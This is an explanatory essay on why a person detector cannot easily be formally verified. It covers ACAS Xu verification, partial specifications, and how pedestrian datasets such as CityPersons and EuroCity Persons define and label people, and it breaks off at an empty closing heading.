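# Can a neural network be proved to recognise people? The missing formal specification of "an image containing a person"

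## Stating what has to be proved

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs. Over the last decade researchers have extended it to neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This has worked best where the requirement is easy to write down. The obvious requirement for a network that recognises people in camera images is that it recognises every image containing a person, but nobody has defined "an image containing a person" mathematically.

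Suppose a delivery robot drives through lobbies and along pavements. It has a colour camera with a resolution of 52 by 52 pixels, and a neural network that classifies each image as "person" or "no person". The robot stops when the network answers "person". An engineer at the manufacturer has to prove that the network never misses anyone, and an inspector has to decide whether the engineer has proved it.

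### The image, the detector and the claim

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so an image of 52 × 52 pixels is a list x of 52 × 52 × 3 = 8,112 numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-down object detector that takes images in this format, used in the yearly contest for verification tools. Even at this small size, there are 256 to the power 8,112 possible lists, about 10^19,536, and nearly all of them look like television static. Testing them one by one is hopeless, because a computer that had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27.

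The network under examination, the detector, is a function f that takes x and returns an answer. Nobody writes f by hand. Developers collect m images with labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), where each y is "person" or "no person", and an optimisation program then adjusts the network's weights w to make this quantity small, in the notation of Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*:

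(1/m) · Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w)

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the network's answer departs from the label, R(w) is a penalty on complicated weights, and λ sets how much that second penalty counts. The sum has no term for any image outside the m examples. Developers hope that a network with a low loss on the examples will also do well on new images, and it often does, but the training procedure does not guarantee this for any particular new image, as the engineer wants.

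A verifier is a program that tries to supply a proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists what it needs: a model of the system, a model of the system's environment, and the property that the system must have in that environment. If the property holds, the verifier reports that it does, and some tools also produce a proof that others can check. If the property fails, the verifier normally returns a counterexample, which is a concrete case where the system breaks the property. The verifier may also run out of time and return nothing.

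For a single network the environment comes down to the inputs that can arrive, and the whole requirement fits into one sentence with two halves. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

P is the precondition, which picks out the inputs that the sentence covers. Q is the postcondition, which the output must satisfy for each of them. Together they make up the specification. A counterexample is an x for which P holds and Q(f(x)) does not. For the robot, let P be the set of all images that contain a person. The claim to be proved is then

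for all x in P: f(x) = person

The engineer has every part of this line except P. The function f is a file of weights, and the postcondition is a comparison of two words. A verifier can use P only if it is written as conditions on the 8,112 numbers rather than as an English phrase, and no single number has a fixed bearing on whether somebody is in view. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects, but did not offer one. The later survey by Seshia and colleagues calls a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write for any task that mimics human perception.

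A detector that answers "person" to every image would satisfy the claim, but a robot using it would never leave the depot. This defect is smaller, and easy to overlook because it errs on the side of safety. To rule it out, the engineer also needs a second claim that f(x) = no person for images outside P, perhaps with some allowance for false alarms. The second claim depends on P as much as the first does.

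### A network whose inputs have units

The difficulty doesn't lie in neural networks as such, as the field's best-known success shows. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware, and then trained 45 small neural networks, totalling under three megabytes, to replace it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a verifier and used it on these networks. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks with a continuous range of inputs, because a fault can lie between any two tested points.

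Each network has five inputs, all physical quantities. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the lowest score wins. One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote down, the third on their list, concerns an intruder straight ahead and coming closer. Its precondition is this:

| Input | Unit | Condition |
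| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the intruder | feet | between 1,500 and 1,800 |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | radians | between −0.06 and 0.06 |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | radians | at least 3.10 |
| Own speed | feet per second | at least 980 |
| Speed of the intruder | feet per second | at least 960 |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. Anyone can picture the scene from the table. A relative heading of 3.10 radians is close to π, so the aircraft are flying in almost exactly opposite directions, and at these speeds they cover the distance between them in less than a second. An engineer who thinks the distance range is too narrow can widen it by changing a number.

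A verifier can also process this form. The conditions are linear inequalities, and so is the negated postcondition, which is that "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four. The network is nearly linear too, consisting of weighted sums and 300 ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once each unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the whole network is a linear function, and checking whether some input meets all the inequalities is a linear programming problem, for which good algorithms have existed since the 1940s. But 300 units allow up to 2^300 combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues avoided most of them by letting the search temporarily violate a unit's rule, repairing the violation later, and splitting into two cases only where repairs kept failing. On the property in the table, the search went on average no more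 than 22 nested splits deep.

They checked it on 42 of the 45 networks, and the verifier proved the property for all 42 in just under eight hours of total computing time. The three they left out are for aircraft with a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least a minute before they lose vertical separation, where "clear of conflict" may well be good advice. The tools have improved a great deal since. In the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, 139 with a proof and 47 with a counterexample, under a limit of about two minutes per problem.

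Besides having inputs with units, ACAS Xu had the advantage of a lookup table that set out the intended behaviour before the networks existed. When a network did something odd, the engineers could look up what it should have done. The robot's engineer has no such table, and the nearest thing to one is a person looking at the image.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

Verification researchers call a verifier sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. When a sound verifier reports a specification as proved, the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition, including inputs no one has seen. A long run of successful tests does not guarantee this. A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it and check the result.

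Actual tools fall somewhat short of this. Katz and colleagues proved their method mathematically sound, but their program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and they said their safeguards against accumulated rounding error did not guarantee soundness. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the verifier works on a translation of the network into an exchange format, often treated as if its numbers were exact, whereas the robot runs the real program on a real chip. Some tools gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition, even though a wrong answer lost 150 points and a right one earned 10. The top-ranked tool settled 3,164 problems in the main track and had one result judged incorrect; the fourth-ranked had 94. These counts include both false proofs and faulty or missing counterexamples, so they don't measure unsoundness directly. They can also omit false proofs, because a false proof goes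 unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample. The competition therefore includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

I would still expect these faults to shrink with engineering effort, through exact arithmetic or proofs that an independent program can check.

Better engineering, such as exact arithmetic or proofs checked by an independent program, can reduce such faults, but it cannot fix a wrong specification.

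The second ACAS Xu property states that when the intruder is more than ten miles away and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst of the five scores. The verifier refuted it on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this later turned out to be acceptable behaviour, so the requirement was wrong. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and an aircraft that is already turning may go on getting advice to turn. The eighth property also produced a counterexample, but that one exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which the developers meant to fix by retraining. The verifier gave each counterexample as five numbers, so it took people who knew what the system was for to tell whether the network or the requirement was wrong.

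For the robot, making P too narrow is worse than making it too wide. If P is too wide and includes some images of an empty corridor with a coat stand, the verifier may return one of these as a counterexample, and the engineer will see the coat stand and correct P. If P is too narrow and leaves out people in wheelchairs, the verifier can pass the detector with nothing in its output to reveal the gap, and if P is empty, it will pass every detector.

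### Working without P

The engineer can try to define P by setting conditions on pixel values. Alternatively, P could be the set of images that human viewers agree show a person.

Another option is to replace P with a set that has an exact description. Seshia and colleagues suggest describing the scene instead of the image, including who and what is present, where they are, and what the surroundings are like. A rendering procedure then computes an image from the description. Positions and angles are quantities with units, so the engineer can again write inequalities, much as for ACAS Xu. The proof then covers the images that the procedure produces, but it doesn't establish that the robot's camera records the same ones. Alternatively, a second neural network could decide which images count as containing a person.

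The engineer could also move the requirement from the detector to the whole robot, as Seshia and colleagues recommended in 2017. Their example is a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. For the robot, the distance would be to the nearest person. This requirement doesn't mention pixels, and it is closer to what a bystander cares about, since missing somebody forty metres away for a moment does no harm. But a proof still has to account for the camera, so somebody must specify which images can arise when a person stands at a given spot. In a later survey, Seshia and colleagues discuss constraints on a network's inputs that they had derived from a requirement on the whole vehicle. They describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

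The engineer can instead make a weaker claim. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the most common approach is to restrict the claim to a small region around each training image. The property to prove is then local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every image within a stated small distance of a given one. The 52 × 52 detector in the 2026 competition comes with 72 specifications, all of this kind. Each requires that at least one of the detector's boxes still reports the same object, with enough confidence, however the image changes within the bound. A verifier can check these specifications because P does not appear in them, but they do not constrain what the detector does with a person whose image is not close to any of the chosen ones.

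## Writing the definition as conditions on an image

The most direct way to obtain P is to write down what a person looks like. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, set out what VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving verifiers their specifications, lets an engineer require of an input. It comes down to a lower and an upper bound for each number:

aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ

Bounding each input separately suits ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but not P. Any pixel can be black in one picture of a person and white in another, depending on the person's coat and the wall behind them, so the bounds on every pixel have to run from 0 to 255. The smallest set defined by such bounds that contains P is therefore the set of all images.

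Useful conditions would have to concern how pixels relate to each other, which means shapes and parts.

### A head above a torso

Suppose the engineer tries "there is a head above a torso". An image belongs to P if it has two regions H and T such that

Head(H) and Torso(T) and Above(H, T)

"Above" is easy to define by comparing the average row of the pixels in H with the average row of those in T. This excludes somebody lying on the floor, but the engineer can add a case for that. "Head" is harder to define. It might be a round region the colour of skin. One formula for roundness is the ratio of a region's area to the square of its perimeter. Skin colour would be a range of red, green and blue values, but skin differs between people, its recorded colour changes with the lighting, and a head seen from behind shows hair or a hat. A range wide enough to cover all of this also includes the colours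 of cardboard boxes and wooden doors.

Defining a head by its parts, such as eyes and ears, means defining those parts too, and the parts become smaller than a pixel before the engineer reaches one that needs no definition. If the robot's camera has a 60-degree field of view, an adult five metres away is about 15 pixels high, the head about two pixels and an eye a quarter of a pixel.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through this exercise for pedestrians, as part of a study of whether the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, can be applied to machine learning. Their candidate was an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and standing. In logical notation, where ∃ means "there are" and ∧ means "and", they wrote it like this:

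Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

They then pointed out that the formula defines "pedestrian", a concept nobody can fully specify, in terms of "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", which nobody can fully specify either. Deciding whether an array of pixels satisfies Ped1 requires defining those words first. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem and relate it to the question in cognitive science of how symbols get their meaning.

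The formula also omits the head, h, from the list of connected parts, apparently by mistake, so a head lying beside the body would satisfy it. Nothing in it requires the body to be standing, either. A human reader corrects both problems without noticing, because they know what a person looks like, but a verifier would apply the formula as written.

Every formal language needs a vocabulary of basic terms whose meanings are fixed before anyone writes a formula. For ACAS Xu, the inputs supplied that vocabulary, but an image supplies only rows, columns and colour values. This is easy to overlook because people share a vocabulary in ordinary speech. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "relatively straightforward" to describe precisely which tiles of a CAPTCHA (the picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) contain a traffic light. That is fair for instructions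 to a person who already knows what traffic lights look like.

In recent work, the vocabulary for requirements comes from outside the image. *RBT4DNN* (2025) presents a method for testing networks against written requirements, using a glossary of visual features such as "has feathers". Each feature is either present in an image or absent, and the engineer combines them with "and", "or" and "not". The requirements are easy to read, but "has feathers", like Head(h), is not a condition on pixel values. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), the engineer supplies a reference image instead of a word. A pretrained network converts the image into a list of numbers, and the requirement is about how similar the robot's current view is to the reference image. This avoids the glossary, but similarity then depends on the weights of a second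 network.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest a language closer to the image, a wire-frame model of the body. Their example is the Deformable Part Model, an older technique for detecting pedestrians. It scores how well each body part matches some patch of the image and deducts points when the parts are in unlikely positions relative to each other. A threshold on the total score defines an exact set of images. People can understand the layout of the parts by looking at it, so Salay and Czarnecki are willing to call such a model a specification even though developers train it partly from examples.

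That seems too generous for the robot's purposes. The layout is readable, but whether a patch counts as a leg depends on what the developers' examples happened to contain. Salay and Czarnecki themselves require that a human be able to understand the limits of the set that a specification describes. An inspector could see that a part model includes two legs, but could hardly tell whether legs under a long skirt would count.

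### The circularity argument

Several researchers have argued that this search is bound to fail, because a successful definition would already be a detector. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses the example of a car that has to slow down whenever a stop sign appears. Formalising this would mean describing the position, shape and orientation of all possible stop signs at the level of pixels. Anyone who could do that, the paper argues, could program a detection algorithm from the result, and machine learning "would not be necessary in the first place". *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about pedestrians. To state that a car has detected every pedestrian in an image, one has to know whether there are any and where, and a faultless way of getting this from the image would already solve the network's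 task. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) makes the argument more cautiously about pictures of dogs and cats, saying that with such a definition "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

The caution is justified, because a definition need not be a procedure. Researchers have trained networks to sort lists, and Seshia and colleagues note that these have the same kind of specification as ordinary programs. An output is correct if no number is larger than the next one, and if it contains the same numbers as the input, each equally often. This definition doesn't include a method for sorting. Checking the order of a thousand numbers takes 999 comparisons, while sorting them by comparing pairs takes at least 8,530 in the worst case.

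Bollig has an even smaller example, a network with three ReLU units that returns the larger of two numbers. A second network of the same shape, with less tidy weights, returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2. The definition of a maximum (at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them) shows that this is wrong, regardless of how the second network computes it.

Yes-or-no tasks can also have definitions that are not procedures. A defender of the circularity argument could object that a sorted list can be inspected, while checking the answer "person" means doing the whole task again. But a whole number is composite if it is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and the fast tests for very large numbers do not use this one-line definition to look for the two factors. Similarly, P could be defined by saying that x belongs to P if there is some scene with a person in view that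 the camera would turn into x. Nobody could use this as a detector, since it would mean searching through all possible scenes, but a proof could start from it by reasoning about scenes rather than pixels. Girard-Satabin and colleagues go on to propose this, with a simulator in place of the camera.

An exact definition also wouldn't remove the need for machine learning. The developers of ACAS Xu had a complete table of the right answers but still trained networks because the table was too big. If somebody found an exact test for P that took an hour per image, the robot would still need its network because the test would be too slow, but the engineer could then check the network against the test.

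The argument does work for conditions written directly on pixel values, which is the form that verifiers accept. Checking these conditions only requires inserting the 8,112 numbers. If the list of conditions were short, this would take a tiny fraction of a second, and the manufacturer would install the list instead of the network. No manufacturer does so, which is good evidence that nobody has such a list. Leucker, in *Formal verification of neural networks*, even argues that machine learning is popular because no formal specification exists. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who work for the car supplier Denso, the carmaker Audi and the research institute fortiss, name two main obstacles to verifying such networks: the difficulty of characterising camera input as constraints and the networks' size.

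None of this rules out a definition. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, so once people have settled which of them count, P is a finite set, and a list of its members would define it exactly. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) states that a formula for whether an image shows a panda "cannot be implemented mathematically", which is false for such images if taken literally.

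Such a list would be impractically long. Training sets alone run from thousands to hundreds of millions of items, and Cordeiro and colleagues consider it infeasible to write even those into a specification. The practical question is therefore how short a definition of P can be. Computer scientists measure this by the length of the shortest program that produces the required output, known as Kolmogorov complexity. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) reports a conjecture that, for many tasks, any formal description needs at least a million lines of code. Its examples include translation and drafting emails, and it offers no proof for these or for vision. If the conjecture holds for P, faster computers would not solve the problem, because nobody could check a million lines well enough to notice that they leave out, for example, people in wheelchairs.

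### What the camera loses

The finite list depends on people having settled which images count, and that is less simple than it sounds. Write c(s) for the image that the robot's camera records of a scene s. In scene s₁ a woman is standing in a lobby. In scene s₂ a lifelike mannequin stands in the same place, in the same clothes and the same light. If the two look alike to the camera, then

c(s₁) = c(s₂) = x

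and the detector, which receives only x, gives the same answer both times. Whichever answer it gives is wrong about one of the scenes. More training data would not help, and neither would a larger network, because the difference between the scenes is not in the image.

Convincing mannequins are rare in lobbies, but distance can also make a person indistinguishable from an object. At forty metres, with the 60-degree view assumed above, one pixel spans almost 90 centimetres. A person is then two pixels high and about half a pixel wide, and many pieces of street furniture can produce the same two pixels. A second camera or a few seconds of video would distinguish many such pairs of scenes, but some pairs may remain indistinguishable whatever sensors are used.

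Unlike the circularity argument, this one proves that no function of the image alone gives the right answer for every scene. The proof applies to a human looking at the image as much as to a network. Its consequences for P depend on which of at least three meanings "contains a person" is given.

It can mean that a person is *present* in the scene the camera points at. This is closest to what a bystander cares about, but it is a fact about the scene rather than the image, since somebody hidden behind a pillar is still present. To cover everyone who is present, P would have to include every image that a scene with a person in it could produce, including nearly every picture of a lobby with a pillar or a door. A detector that met the claim would make the robot stop almost everywhere.

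"Containing a person" can mean that a person is *visible*. Given a full description of the scene, this can be defined exactly. A person is visible if removing them from the scene changes enough pixels in the computed image. Somebody has to decide how many are enough, since a fingertip at the edge of a door may change only one. The mannequin does not make this version of the claim unprovable, because some scene with a visible person also produces x. That puts x in P, so the claim requires the detector to answer "person". The detector will then raise a false alarm whenever a mannequin produces x, and the engineer has to allow for these false alarms in the second claim, about images without people.

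Finally, it can mean that a person is *recognisable*, so that human viewers who see only the image would agree that it shows one. Once the engineer fixes who the viewers are and how long they may look, this depends on the image alone, and the lost information no longer matters. The mannequin's image counts as showing a person by definition. But P excludes images of people whom the viewers miss, such as somebody in dark clothes in an unlit corridor, so the robot could run into that person without the detector violating its specification.

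| Scene | Present | Visible | Recognisable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult five metres away in good light | yes | yes | yes |
| Adult hidden behind a pillar | yes | no | no |
| Adult forty metres away, two pixels high | yes | yes, if two pixels are enough | no |
| A sleeve at the edge of the image | yes | depends on the threshold | depends on the viewers |
| Lifelike mannequin, nobody else there | no | no | yes |

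An inspector should therefore ask which column the engineer's P belongs in. A proof about recognisable people does not cover the adult behind the pillar, and no proof about single images could cover that adult unless the detector were useless.

The distinction between recognisability and visibility also helps in interpreting the view of Seshia and colleagues that tasks mimicking human perception are "very hard, if not impossible" to specify. Their earlier paper called such specifications "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Recognisability is close to this, since the right answer is whatever the human viewers give. Visibility depends on geometry and optics, for which there are equations. Specifying it would mean describing every scene and every person, which is an enormous task but does not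 require a theory of how people see. Both meanings seem very hard to specify, but neither has been proved impossible to specify.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki also examined what the missing definition means for ISO 26262. The standard is based on the assumption that engineers can completely specify what a safety-relevant component must do, and then check each stage of development against that specification. Salay and Czarnecki counted how many of its recommended methods still apply when this assumption fails, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply, even if engineers can read and understand the program. With a specification but an unreadable program, such as a neural network, 97 per cent of the testing methods and 26 per cent of the verification methods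 still apply.

So they propose to rewrite the requirement. Where a complete specification is impossible, developers should state the strongest partial one they can and set requirements for the training and test data. A partial specification is a constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy, though it may allow several outputs for some inputs. Developers can use it during training, try to prove afterwards that the network satisfies it, or check it while the vehicle is driving and react when the network violates it.

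For a detector, the constraints can take two forms. A sufficient condition S describes images that certainly contain a person, and the requirement is

for all x: S(x) ⇒ f(x) = person

Salay and Czarnecki offer Ped1, the standing figure with two arms and two legs, as an example. It is not a necessary condition, as they point out, because somebody may be sitting in a wheelchair, have lost an arm, or have their head hidden behind an object. A necessary condition N is one that every image of a person meets:

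for all x: f(x) = person ⇒ N(x)

Their example is that the object is less than 8 feet tall. They add "with high likelihood" to both conditions. The qualifier is necessary because a statue satisfies Ped1, and Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall.

Only the sufficient conditions can support the claim that the robot's detector never misses anyone. Each one the engineer writes and proves covers part of P, such as standing adults, wheelchair users or crouching children, but the method gives her no way to know when the parts cover all of P. Necessary conditions limit false alarms, and a detector that never answered "person" would satisfy all of them.

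They are much easier to write, though, and that is the case for them. Here is one that a verifier could process today: if all 8,112 values lie between 0 and 5, the answer is "no person". The image is practically black, so no viewer would recognise anybody in it. The precondition consists of simple bounds, and a proof would cover 6 to the power 8,112 images. A detector that failed would have an obvious defect. (The robot should still stop when its camera goes dark, but that is a requirement on the robot, not on the detector.)

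The 8-foot rule cannot be written as a condition on the image alone, because an object twice as tall and twice as far away fills the same pixels. Checking the rule requires a distance measurement from another sensor. Salay and Czarnecki's suggestion that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, because the figure may be a mannequin, has the same drawback. They acknowledge that such contextual constraints require a wider description of the situation than the input provides.

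They also recommend invariants, which are changes to the input that must leave the answer as it was. An invariant relates two images to each other, so it seems to avoid the question of which images show a person. One of their examples is a function that moves the content of the image one pixel to the right:

for all x: f(moveRight(x)) = f(x)

Taken literally, this invariant allows only detectors that always answer "person" or always answer "no person". Suppose each move fills the empty column on the left with black. After 52 moves the robot's image is entirely black, and since no single move may change the answer, f gives every image the same answer as a black one. Salay and Czarnecki mean that a pedestrian remains a pedestrian in another part of the image, which is true as long as the pedestrian is still in view. To add that condition, the engineer needs P again. In Seshia and colleagues'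 version, objects move within the image, so someone must specify which pixels belong to the object and what was behind it.

Sometimes the engineer can avoid the word "person". Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers, before using machine learning, check whether they can substitute a stricter requirement that can be specified completely. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" can't be specified completely, but they think "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can, and that it can be met with laser or radar sensors and conventional programming. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a system that finds all obstacles finds all pedestrians. That may be enough for a slow delivery robot, provided the manufacturer adds a distance sensor and accepts that the robot will also stop for objects such as suitcases. It is not enough when the system must treat people differently from things, as in Salay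 and Czarnecki's example of a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is the pedestrian.

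## Defining people by labelled examples and human judgement

Developers of person detectors have no formula for P. Instead, they pay annotators to draw boxes around the people in thousands of photographs, following written instructions, and then train and test the network on the labelled photographs. *Annotation Instruction*, a help page from the labelling-tool company Kognic, describes such a document as "a specification of what you want to be annotated". A verifier can't use it, but it settles many of the cases that "an image containing a person" leaves open. It also gives the engineer a working definition, under which an image belongs to P if an annotator who follows the instructions would mark at least one person in it.

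### What annotators mark as a person

Two groups have published their rules for labelling people in street scenes in enough detail to compare. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, added boxes for 35,016 people to 5,000 photographs taken from a car in Germany and neighbouring countries. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, labelled more than 238,200 people in about 47,300 photographs from 31 European cities.

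Researchers disagree about whether to penalise a detector for reporting a depiction or reflection of a person. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators search every photograph for "fake humans", which include posters, statues, mannequins and reflections in mirrors or windows, and mark them as regions to ignore. Detecting a person in one of these regions doesn't affect the detector's score. Braun and colleagues gave posters and reflections a class of their own, and they count a detection there as an error. They say this stricter policy suits the application, and that anyone who prefers the lenient one can easily switch to it.

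The car industry treats mannequins in a third way, as stand-ins for pedestrians in tests of emergency braking. SAE International's *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023) is intended to provide adult and child mannequins that are representative of real pedestrians to cameras, laser scanners and radar. In such a test the correct label for an image of a mannequin is "person", so a detector that distinguished mannequins from people and ignored them would fail.

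Datasets disagree even about some real people, such as wheelchair users. Braun and colleagues label them as riders, together with cyclists. Zhang and colleagues reserve "rider" for people on bicycles and motorbikes and sort everyone else by posture, which presumably makes a wheelchair user a "sitting person". *nuScenes* (2020), a dataset for driverless cars, has a separate wheelchair label but drops it from the detection task, so a detector can miss every wheelchair user without lowering its score. A table in *data card nuScenes* lists only 503 boxes for wheelchair users, compared with 208,240 for adult pedestrians. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot, "walking or running", which excludes wheelchair users and, taken literally, anyone standing still.

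People behind glass raise a similar problem. Braun and colleagues had them labelled but don't test detectors on them. Annotators following Kitware's video-labelling guide, *MEVA Annotation Definitions*, should include people seen through clear windows of buildings and vehicles. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists labelling mistakes in what appears to be EuroCity Persons, where annotators had marked "fake person instances" as distant groups of people. Its examples are posters, reflections on cars and passengers visible through bus windows. The passengers are real, so whether marking them was a mistake depends on the labelling rule. Somebody visible behind a closed glass door is in no danger from the delivery robot, and the manufacturer has to decide whether the robot should stop for them.

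Both groups also set a minimum size and a minimum visible share. The usual CityPersons test only requires a detector to find pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels high and at most 35 per cent hidden. The corresponding EuroCity Persons test covers people over 40 pixels high and less than 40 per cent hidden. The EuroCity Persons annotators do not individually mark people under 20 pixels high.

The robot's engineer can't copy these limits, because her whole image is only 52 pixels high. With the 60-degree field of view assumed earlier, a 1.70-metre adult is 50 pixels high at about a metre and a half. The CityPersons limit wouldn't require the detector to find anyone farther away, and even the 20-pixel limit corresponds to less than four metres. She would do better to choose a distance at which the robot must react and calculate the pixel height from it.

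For a detector that draws boxes, the rules must also specify how much of a partly hidden person the box should enclose. Waymo, the driverless-car company, encloses only the visible part in its camera labels, while Braun and colleagues had annotators estimate the full outline. Under the latter's rules, a detection counts if its box and the labelled box overlap by more than half of the area they cover together. Suppose a parked car hides the lower 60 per cent of a pedestrian, and the detector draws a box exactly around the visible part. The overlap is 40 per cent, so the pedestrian counts as missed and the box as a false alarm. This doesn't affect the robot, which only needs a yes or no.

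### Five images under two rule sets

We can apply the rules of each dataset's usual pedestrian test to five hypothetical photographs, each showing one of the following in an otherwise empty street. The cameras have nearly the same resolution, so the pixel heights are comparable. "Either" means the detector gets no credit for finding the figure and no penalty for missing it.

| Image | CityPersons | EuroCity Persons |
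| --- | --- | --- |
| Life-size poster of an actress | either | must not detect |
| Mannequin in a shop doorway | either | no explicit rule |
| Man in a wheelchair, 120 pixels high | either, as a sitting person | either; must detect in the test for riders |
| Woman standing behind a clean shop window | must detect, since there is no exception for glass | either |
| Man standing in the open, 45 pixels high | either, because he is too small | must detect |

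No row pairs "must detect" with "must not detect", so a single detector could satisfy both rule sets. But the two sets agree on only one image, the one with the wheelchair user, whom neither pedestrian test requires the detector to find.

The table also shows that these rules define two sets of images instead of a single set P. The detector must answer "person" on every image in P⁺ and must not do so on any image in P⁻. Some images belong to neither set.

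A gap is sensible for posters and for shapes that nobody can make out. Engineers don't have to rule on cases where either answer would do, and Zhang and colleagues' detector improved when they stopped treating such regions as background in training. But the gap also contains people. Only 83 per cent of the people labelled in CityPersons count as pedestrians under its rules, so the pedestrian test leaves out about 6,000 riders, sitting people and people in unusual postures. It also leaves out roughly 44 per cent of the pedestrians because they are too hidden, so a detector could miss everyone in both groups and still get a perfect score.

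Changing the rules also changes the scores. Researchers usually report a miss rate, the share of people not found, averaged over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. Braun and colleagues trained and tested a detector on CityPersons and got a miss rate of 17.2 per cent with their own limits on size and visibility, but 12.2 per cent with those of Zhang and colleagues. In another comparison, using the same network and photographs, a pedestrian detector had a miss rate of 9.4 per cent on EuroCity Persons when the test ignored cyclists mistaken for pedestrians, and 11.0 per cent when it counted them as false alarms.

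An inspector who reads "our detector misses 9 per cent of people" therefore has to ask which labelling rules were used, and which version of them. Kognic's tool lets customers keep several revisions of an instruction. The older Caltech dataset has both original and corrected labels, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish between scores on the two sets.

### How far annotators agree

An instruction defines a set only to the extent that different annotators who follow it mark the same things. Braun and colleagues required that missed people and labels where there was no person each stay within 1 per cent of the number labelled, and a second team checked the first team's work. To check whether the labels met this standard, they ran their best detector on the test photographs and reviewed its apparent false alarms by hand. In 230 cases, the detector had found a person more than 32 pixels high whom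 the annotators had missed.

Both the human annotators and the detector must have missed some people. The detector missed about 10 per cent of small pedestrians and 30 per cent of heavily hidden ones. To be cautious, Braun and colleagues used the higher rate and divided the 230 overlooked people the detector had found by 0.7. This gives an estimated total of 329 overlooked people, or 0.7 per cent of the roughly 48,000 pedestrians in the test photographs.

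The division assumes that the detector finds people whom annotators overlooked as often as it finds others. That seems doubtful, because somebody in a dark coat in deep shadow is hard for both to spot. If the two tend to miss the same people, the true number is higher than 329, and this method gives no estimate of how much higher. These are also the most important people to label, since a miss rate counts only the labelled people whom the detector misses.

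Braun and colleagues also had three other people relabel 1,000 pedestrians, and compared the median of their answers with the original labels. For pedestrians up to 200 pixels high, the sides of the boxes differed by less than 1.4 pixels on average. Body orientation differed by about 20 degrees for the smallest figures and about 10 for large ones. This is close agreement about where a person is. The experiment could not reveal disagreement about whether, for example, a dark shape in a doorway is a person, because everybody in the sample was unobstructed and already labelled as a pedestrian. Under Kitware's instructions, several annotators label each clip to measure their agreement, which can reveal such cases.

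Doubtful cases also matter for training. In another experiment, Braun and colleagues deliberately damaged the training labels and measured the effect on the miss rate, which was 9.4 per cent with undamaged labels.

| Damage to the training labels | Miss rate, per cent |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.4 |
| 10 per cent of the boxes deleted | 10.2 |
| 25 per cent of the boxes deleted | 11.7 |
| 20 per cent extra boxes at random places | 9.4 |
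| 10 per cent extra boxes around things that resemble people | 12.7 |

The lookalikes were a half-trained detector's 11,000 most confident false alarms. Adding twice as many boxes at random places did no measurable harm. Annotators who are careless about lookalikes can therefore do more damage than annotators who miss a quarter of the people.

### People's performance as the standard

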